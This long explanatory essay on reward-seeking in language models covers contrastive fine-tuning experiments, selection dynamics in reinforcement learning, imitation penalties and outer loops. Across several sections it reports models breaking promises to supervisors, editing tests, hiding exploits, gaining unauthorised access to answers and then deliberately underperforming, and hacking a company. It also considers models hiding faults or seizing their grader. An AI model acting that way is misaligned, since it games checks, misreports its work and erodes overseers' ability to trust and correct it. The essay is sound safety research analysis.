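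Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that pursues its grader's approval and a model that pursues its developers' intentions behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the model's beliefs about the grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well. In one trial, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

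Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by further training. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, from a fictional world in which the grader preferred one style of computer code and another party preferred the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If f is a feature of the code, such as double quotation marks, their measure is

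grader gap = R(grader prefers f, other party prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, other party prefers f)

where R is how often the model's code has the feature. A copy pair that used double quotation marks 90% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second would have a gap of 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the other party would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero.

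The second party is necessary because, in early trials, a model that learned only that the grader liked a certain style often inferred that users liked it too. The model could then have adopted the style to help users. The documents also never showed an AI system following anyone's preference. If they had, the model could simply have imitated that system.

They applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a single training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so these were not the versions OpenAI released. The documents described four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three code features, six pairings of the parties and two directions of preference. Averaged over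 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. If later checkpoints had merely absorbed the documents better, those other gaps should have grown too. The increase was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on some of the other task sets.

A second experiment used honesty in place of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but couldn't complete its task without it.

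| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken promises about as often before reading any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to do so. They revealed how much its honesty depended on the grader. Percentage points can understate a change when a rate is already close to 0 or 100%, so the researchers preferred log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), when measuring coding style. On that scale, the gap in the promise test is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

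The method also gave the expected results on models known to cheat. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had used outcome rewards to train two models that edited the tests meant to check their code. In one, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap for one coding feature rose from 33 points in the original model to 86. In the other, based on Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15.

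Højmark and colleagues also trained a model to please graders without giving it any reward. They told gpt-oss-120b to act on the grader's behalf and kept the attempts in which it did so. They then removed the instruction and rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing the grader looked like the model's own aim. They fine-tuned the model on these transcripts purely by imitation, and in one test it favoured the grader over users by 81 points. Outcome rewards may encourage reward-seeking, but a system can also learn it, like any other goal, by imitation.

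### Where else reward-seeking has appeared

The evidence for an increase during training comes from one run of one model, on mostly short tasks. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reward training on checkable answers. It didn't find the effect. Such training may not always produce reward-seeking, or the documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs, since Højmark and colleagues had needed many revisions to make the method reliable. They had also warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

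Other evidence suggests that reward-seeking can stay confined to certain situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model, called Hacker Opus, learned to cheat readily. But on questions that had nothing to do with hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do these things only when the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was plainly visible.

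Hacker Opus thus pursued a high score competently, but only in the role of a system being graded, much as a language model tries to win for White only while it plays White. According to Astral Codex Ten, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist holds more generally that reflexes such as a clickbait writing style carry over from training into ordinary use, but elaborate schemes to get a high score don't.

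This is not fully reassuring, because models sometimes misjudge whether they are being graded, according to Højmark and colleagues. An agent doing real work on a company's computers may see much that looks like a training task. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. That model learned by copying examples, and its misbehaviour spread further than that of the model trained on reward. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the training method.

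Højmark and colleagues report that METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

Such comparisons can't show how much reward training contributes, because the models also differ in size, pretraining text, fine-tuning examples and safety training, and their developers publish few details about any of these. A low cheating rate might reflect less reward training, better-designed rewards, more effort to train cheating away, or a model that recognises when it is being tested. The o3 checkpoints are more informative because they come from successive stages of the same run.

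### Why longer and more varied training might matter

Reward training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't earn the reward. Suppose that in 20% of its attempts a model considers what the grader will check, and that these attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. If training keeps only the successes and the model then reproduces the mixture it has kept, the trait's share rises to

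(0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 27%

The increase of 7 percentage points equals Cov(w, z)/w̄, where z is 1 for attempts with the trait and 0 for the rest, w is the chance of success and w̄ is its average. This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If the difference in success rates lasted for ten rounds, the share of attempts with the trait would reach about 94%. Thinking about the grader might contribute nothing to this growth, since careful attempts might both succeed more often and happen to mention the grader.

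*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a small artificial policy. The policy was rewarded only for the quality of its actions, but a trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common during training, and one that tended to accompany poor actions became rarer. A trait that no action displayed stayed absent, no matter how well it would have fitted the reward.

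Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework separates the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The variety of the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy mathematical model, proposes that more varied reward training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

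A simple calculation shows why varied training environments could matter. Suppose a habit suited to one environment starts out 1,000 times as likely as reasoning about the reward, and each round of training multiplies the weight of anything that works by 1.1. After 100 rounds in that environment, both have grown equally, so the habit is still 1,000 times as likely. If the 100 rounds are instead split evenly among ten environments that each need a different habit, each habit grows for only 10 rounds, while reasoning about the reward works everywhere and grows for all 100. It ends up about five times as likely as any one of the habits.

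Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training, however unlikely it was at the start. The calculation above assumes that what a model learns about reward in one environment carries over fully to the others. Of the assumptions involved, this one most needs testing.

The varied-training argument also applies to traits other than reward-seeking. Understanding what the user wants, checking one's work and trying another method when the first fails are useful in almost every environment. Where the grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, an honest problem-solver scores as well as a reward-seeker, so variety alone favors neither. The reward-seeker gains its advantage on faulty tasks, where a correct solution fails or a trick passes, so the argument depends partly on the quality of the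 graders.

Training on outcomes also favors correcting mistakes, especially on long tasks. For example, a model might make a mistake at 1% of steps. In 90% of attempts it never corrects its mistakes, and in the other 10% it checks its work and succeeds 95% of the time, whatever the length of the task. On a 10-step task, unchecked attempts succeed 90% of the time, so keeping only the successes raises the share of checked attempts from 10% to just 10.5%. On a 500-step task, unchecked attempts succeed less than 1% of the time, and the same selection raises the share of checked attempts to 94%.

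In theory, then, reward training changes an imitator more when developers do more of it, when the tasks are longer, and when the problem-solving methods it teaches carry over from one task to another. All three seem to favour goal pursuit over drift, but they don't determine which goal the system pursues. A model that has learned to keep going until it succeeds could be pursuing the user's goal or a high score, and in most training tasks the two coincide.

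### Whether reward only brings out what imitation taught

Much of this growth might be existing behaviour becoming more common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a strong case for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. They compared base models with versions trained on checkable answers, and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right. The trained versions solved more problems when k was small, but the base models caught up and often solved more when k was large.

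If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A base model with a 2% chance per attempt would therefore solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts more than 99% of the time. Reward training that raised its chance per attempt to 60% would help users a great deal, but it would not increase the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts. If training also made the model abandon an unusual approach that some other problem required, that number would fall.

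Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, obtained similar gains without further training. They drew answers from a base model in a way that favours the answers it already gives a high probability. For example, if three possible answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, raising these to the fourth power and rescaling them gives 87%, 11% and 2%. On several mathematics, programming and science tests, this method came close to reward training and sometimes beat it. It works rather like the chess clone that outplays its demonstrators by always choosing the most popular move.

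On this view, imitation is still the source of a reward-trained model's character. More recent work on how traits spread partly supports this. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* found that reward could not create a trait that was entirely absent. In Redwood Research's behavioural selection model, how likely a pattern of thought is after training depends partly on how likely it was before. Geodesic, a research group that studies models just before heavy reward training, describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which a pattern that is already common appears in more attempts, so training has more opportunities to strengthen it.

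The robot arm partly fits this pattern. OpenVLA needed about half as much practice when it started from 140 demonstrations of the new task, but with enough practice it performed about as well without them. Both versions still relied on the demonstrations in OpenVLA's original training.

But when a task has many parts, making a rare behaviour more common can amount to creating a new one. Suppose a project requires ten separate successes. A base model with a 2% chance of each would complete the project about once in 10¹⁷ attempts, too rarely for anyone to observe. If training raised each chance to 60%, the model would complete it about once in 165. Training would then have made the whole project achievable in practice, even though the base model could already do each step occasionally. Long plans to gain power would be projects of this kind. Agents can now finish a programmer's day of work,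 which is further evidence that results from short problems may not settle the matter.

The early o3 checkpoint broke its promise 16 percentage points more often when it believed the grader would reward this. The same change of belief raised the late checkpoint's rate by 78 points. Since the early checkpoint already had this tendency, reward training may only have strengthened it rather than created it. This distinction matters more for explaining how training works than for safety, because people who rely on a model are affected by what it usually does, even if an earlier version could occasionally have done the same.

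### Penalties for departing from the imitator

If an imitator's human habits keep it safe, developers could try to preserve them while they train it on outcomes. A common method is to choose the policy π with the highest value of

E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here R is the reward, π₀ is the imitator and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π₀) over what the new policy does, so it is large when the policy often does things that the imitator would rarely do. Li and colleagues similarly kept a small imitation term in their robot's training to make it more stable.

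In the simplest case, the best policy multiplies the imitator's probability for each complete course of action by e^(R/β) and then rescales, where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the imitator. Suppose a cloned delivery robot would cut through a private courtyard on one trip in 1,000, and doing so earns one extra point. After training with β = 0.2, the robot would do it on about 13% of trips. With β = 0.1, it would do it on about 96%. Only a penalty that is strong relative to the possible gain in reward keeps the behavior rare, and a penalty that strong also limits what training can improve.

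The size of the penalty is also a poor measure of how serious a departure is, because one decisive choice can add less to it than many harmless changes of style. A robot that always took the courtyard and otherwise copied the imitator exactly would have a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, whether the trip lasted 100 steps or 10,000. Averaged over the longer trip, that is less than 0.001 per step.

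*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, identifies a deeper problem with this kind of penalty. The developers want the agent to avoid things the demonstrator would never do, but the penalty compares the agent with a prediction of the demonstrator. What a person would do in an unprecedented situation is uncertain, so a sensible predictor has to give some probability to many simple courses of action. The agent can then follow one of them with little penalty, even if no person would. A capable agent might also bring about such a situation because the penalty would restrain it less there.

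Suppose two theories explain the drivers' recordings equally well. Under the first, drivers never enter an open courtyard, and under the second, they do so 20% of the time. A predictor that averages the two gives the shortcut through the courtyard a probability of 10%, so a robot that always takes it has a divergence of only about 2.3. If the first theory is right, the robot incurs only a small penalty for regularly doing something no driver would ever do.

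Cohen and colleagues found some signs of the problem when they trained a language model in this way, although they thought the systems of the time were too weak to show it fully. They propose changing the rule from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent would then avoid any action that at least one plausible theory of the demonstrator ruled out, so it could not take the shortcut until it had more evidence. The design is still theoretical, and an agent that followed it would probably ask for help often in unfamiliar situations, which are also where an imitator is most likely to drift.

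### From high scores to power

A model that seeks reward does not necessarily seek power. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, the classic reward-seeker wants a high reward on its current task. A model that cares only about that task would usually not meet Carlsmith's condition for power-seeking, which is that the model must care about results over a long enough period.

It might still seek power on a small scale, if this would help quickly enough. Astral Codex Ten describes how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because this was the way to succeed at the benchmark they were working on. Højmark and colleagues cite another case, in which a version of Claude gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might have looked suspicious. The aim here was only a good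 mark, but a more ambitious system would also gain unauthorised access and hide it.

Some reward-seekers could have such ambitions. A model might seek high scores to avoid being modified, and so protect a different goal until it had more influence. The contrastive method can't distinguish this model from one that values the score for its own sake, because both do what the grader rewards while it is monitoring them. The 87% and 9% in the promise test are therefore evidence of reward-seeking, but not of a plan to gain control.

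Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* finds that score-chasing in current systems is still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly resembles a consistent motive to perform well in training and evaluations. It warns that such motives could eventually lead to human disempowerment. An obvious way to secure high scores permanently would be to take over whatever awards them. An experimenter could look for early signs of this by offering a model lasting control of its grader in exchange for accepting a low score on the present task, an offer that a model motivated only by the present score would decline.

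## Whether drift makes a system safer, and whether developers would keep it

Even if the drift argument is right that systems trained by imitation drift rather than pursue goals, a drifting system could still hurt people by accident. Its developers would also have good commercial reasons to fix the drift.

### Accidents

Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They take their results as some evidence that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like systems pursuing goals they were not trained to have. The meltdown in their example would still harm people living nearby, even though the system gains nothing from it.

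The lack of a goal matters more once people notice that something is wrong. If an engineer takes the controls away from the poetry reader, it has no reason to take them back. A system with the goal of keeping the plant at full power might falsify the temperature readings or lock the engineer out. Suppose a fault costs $1 million an hour. The loss is $2 million if the engineers find the fault after two hours and switch the system off, but $720 million if the system hides it for 30 days.

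Backups also work better against accidents than against deliberate evasion. If two alarms each miss one fault in 20, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss only one fault in 400. A system trying to avoid correction can look for a fault that neither alarm detects, or disable them both. Even for accidents, this calculation is wrong if both alarms rely on copies of the same model, because one strange input might confuse both.

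Being easy to correct doesn't help if a system does the damage before anyone can react. Accidents may also become more serious as models improve. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic at first withheld from the public because of its hacking ability, made fewer careless mistakes than its predecessors. But as the blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Mythos*, people will probably give a more capable model more important work and watch it less closely. If a model makes a fifth as many mistakes but each does ten times as much damage, the total damage doubles.

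Hägele and colleagues also don't think that drift removes the problem of bad goals, because a system can still coherently pursue a goal that its developers trained into it by mistake. They therefore want researchers to worry relatively more about reward hacking and badly chosen training objectives.

### Building persistence out of unreliable parts

An *outer loop* is software that runs a model repeatedly, checks its attempts, saves the useful results and selects what to try next. Developers can use one to build a persistent system from a model that often drifts.

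Suppose a model completes a task in 20% of its attempts and otherwise wanders off. If it makes ten independent attempts, and a reliable checker picks out any success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Saving progress makes an even bigger difference. If a project has ten stages of this difficulty, the model would complete all of them in about one in 10 million single runs. A loop that saves each finished stage and allows ten attempts at each would complete the project 32% of the time, or 99% of the time with 30 attempts per stage.

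These figures hold if the attempts are independent and the checker is never wrong. The table shows how the 89% changes when either condition fails.

| Ten attempts at a task, with an average success rate of 20% | Chance of a correct final result |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts and a reliable checker | 89% |
| The model succeeds 40% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest | 50% |
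| All ten attempts succeed or fail together | 20% |
| Independent attempts, but the checker accepts 10% of wrong results | 69% |

More attempts can't help with tasks that the model always fails. With the poor checker, the first result that passes is wrong more than a quarter of the time, and allowing more attempts wouldn't fix this because the loop stops at that result.

OpenAI used an outer loop on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company divided its AI agents into groups, asked some for a proof and others for a disproof, and encouraged them to explore different approaches. It then used Codex, its coding tool, to collect each group's most useful insights and share them. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI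 gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved more agents to join them. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents running at once, found a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

OpenAI doesn't report how often individual agents went off task, so this is not evidence that they drifted. But if one had gone off task for an hour, thousands of others would have kept working. The whole system could switch to a new approach when an old one failed, even if no single agent would have.

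Retries help less with seizing power than with proving theorems, because a failed proof wastes only computing time, whereas a failed break-in may alert someone. Suppose each attempt again succeeds 20% of the time, and people detect half of the failures and shut the system down. The chance of succeeding within ten attempts then falls from 89% to 33%. People can also inspect what an outer loop saves and what its checker rewards. However, a loop that rewards only profit might keep the attempts that cheated customers, even if the model inside it didn't aim to cheat anyone.

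### Why developers would train drift away

A customer who needs a day of programming will pay little for a system that drifts off task after an hour. According to the selection argument, developers will therefore keep reducing drift, even if a drifting system would be safer.

Developers appear to be shifting toward reinforcement learning. In 2025, Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* that this kind of training could finally give language models expert reliability when the feedback was good enough. He expected agents that could do long stretches of real software work by the end of that year. By February 2026, more than half of the training work at Scale AI, which supplies data to several leading developers, involved reinforcement learning. One of its managers told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement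 Learning, Scale AI Says*, that the share had probably been less than a quarter six months earlier. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the time horizons of recent models were doubling about twice as often as METR had first estimated.

Drift may disappear from some kinds of work sooner than from others. The research group Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began rising faster at about the time developers increased reinforcement learning. Models also began reasoning at greater length around then, so the cause is uncertain. But progress did not speed up on the WeirdML V2 test, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The Scale AI manager also said that what models learn through reinforcement learning carries over only partly to new situations.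 Drift could therefore last longest in work that nobody can grade reliably. TechSpot's examples of such work are creative work and ethical questions.

The selection argument strongly supports the prediction that developers will try to reduce drift, but it doesn't establish what will replace drift. Developers could train a model on demonstrations of recovering from mistakes or put it in a better outer loop, and either would reduce their need for outcome rewards. A system can finish its work reliably without having goals beyond that work.

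### Byrnes's two-way prediction

Steven Byrnes makes a stronger claim in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He predicts that if language models continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never go far enough beyond human knowledge to become superintelligent, and a different kind of AI will get there instead. If someone does make language models superintelligent, he expects them to do it by adding methods that search for actions with desired outcomes. He thinks a different kind of AI is the more likely route. In both cases, the AI's power would come from searching for such actions, and Byrnes expects that search to make it ruthless too.

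Part of Byrnes's reasoning resembles the theory of compounding error. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and industry without anyone to copy. Byrnes argues that to do the same, the models would have to keep updating their weights with new ideas and somehow decide which ones to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate until the whole system broke down. They could make progress by keeping the ideas that produced good results, but the human habits they started with would then influence them less and less.

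Byrnes doubts that notes could replace changes to the weights. He imagines people who have never seen linear algebra trying to invent it in relays, with each person working for an hour and leaving notes for the next. Nobody would have time to absorb the existing concepts well enough to add to them, however good the notes were. In a 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes said that a language model might invent one new mathematical concept, but he did not think it could spend months building on that concept if it existed only in the text the model was reading.

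One reader of the essay replied that people invent things, so a model that failed to invent in the box would be a poor imitator. A better imitator might copy both how people invent and their restraint. Byrnes answered that a model can learn what Joe knows before and after a month of studying category theory, but not the general process that takes Joe from one to the other. Another reader doubted that imitation and the search for outcomes were the only options, since people also learn from things that merely surprise them.

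### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

Within months, AI systems were going well beyond what human mathematicians had proved. The Navier–Stokes result appeared in September. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude.

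These systems could draw on a vast mathematical literature, and Scientific American describes recent work on Navier–Stokes by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's October results included a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that this proof combined many ideas that people had already toyed with. At first glance, though, he found the proof of the full hypothesis completely different.

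Alpöge chose the direction of that work, which was to combine two ideas from a simpler setting. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), some of Claude's advances were beyond Alpöge's command of the mathematics.

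OpenAI's agents also used one new result to reach another, which is a small version of what Byrnes doubted. But the work took only days, and OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. Building whole new fields over many years would be a much harder test.

How far these results count against Byrnes depends on how developers trained the models. OpenAI began training its model on August 28 and was still training it when the proof appeared. In its account of the proof, OpenAI doesn't say how much of the training used imitation and how much used reward. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude.

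In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that a model gains its abilities by learning to predict text in pretraining, and that later methods, including reinforcement learning, mostly draw them out. He measures pretraining by log-perplexity, the average penalty for predicting the next token, using OpenAI's own code as the test text. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the groundbreaking mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. In natural logarithms, that drop is like raising the probability of the right token from 40% to 47%.

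Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied that this measure misses a great deal. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models with almost the same pretraining score:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

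Better prediction does not explain why o3 was so much more capable than GPT-4o. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from the stages after pretraining, but that pretraining then improved rapidly in 2026. The mathematical breakthroughs therefore followed improvements in both pretraining and the later stages, and nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributed.

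The results still mean that Byrnes was wrong about one of two things. If the models got their abilities mainly from imitation, as he believed in February, then imitation can take a system much further beyond human knowledge than he suggested. If the abilities came mainly from reward and outer loops, he was wrong about where current models get them, but his larger prediction could still be right. Mathematics fits the second explanation, because a proof checker provides the kind of test he thought new knowledge would need.

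The results are weak evidence about ruthlessness. In 2014, Nick Bostrom imagined an AI system that turned the solar system into computers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude helped to prove the hypothesis without trying anything like that, so solving a very hard problem does not by itself require a system to seize resources. But a mathematician worked with Claude and guided it, and OpenAI ran its agents in isolation, monitored them and gave them enormous computing power.

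### The case for optimism

Developers could keep tasks short. Liron has found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does what he asks and then waits for the next command. If people approve each stage of a project, the agent doesn't need to pursue anything for long in any single run. But an outer loop can join short tasks into a long project, and companies will be tempted to replace the person who approves each stage with another model. A limit on task length would therefore have to cover the whole loop.

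A good character might also survive reward training. One commenter on Byrnes's essay thought it more than 50% likely that developers could keep a model's character good by training it both before and during any long-term learning. Byrnes expects new learning to dilute that character. If a model starts with 100 units of human text and then learns from 900 units of its own results, human text makes up 10% of the total, and that share keeps falling as it learns more. The commenter's answer was to continue character training throughout. If it made up 5% of every new batch, its share would never fall below 5%, though nobody knows whether that would be enough.

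According to IT之家, an automated measure of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's recent models fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is somewhat encouraging, but Kaplan warned that it is hard to interpret because models have also become better at recognising evaluations.

Even if pursuit eventually replaces drift, a few years of weak pursuit would give researchers time to study capable models that don't resist correction and to develop better ways of monitoring later ones. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on log-perplexity, until they reach specific milestones in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to pursue high scores. That could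 end the period of weak pursuit sooner. Kaplan would prefer to combine several measures, including direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a delay before developers use a new model to help build the next one.
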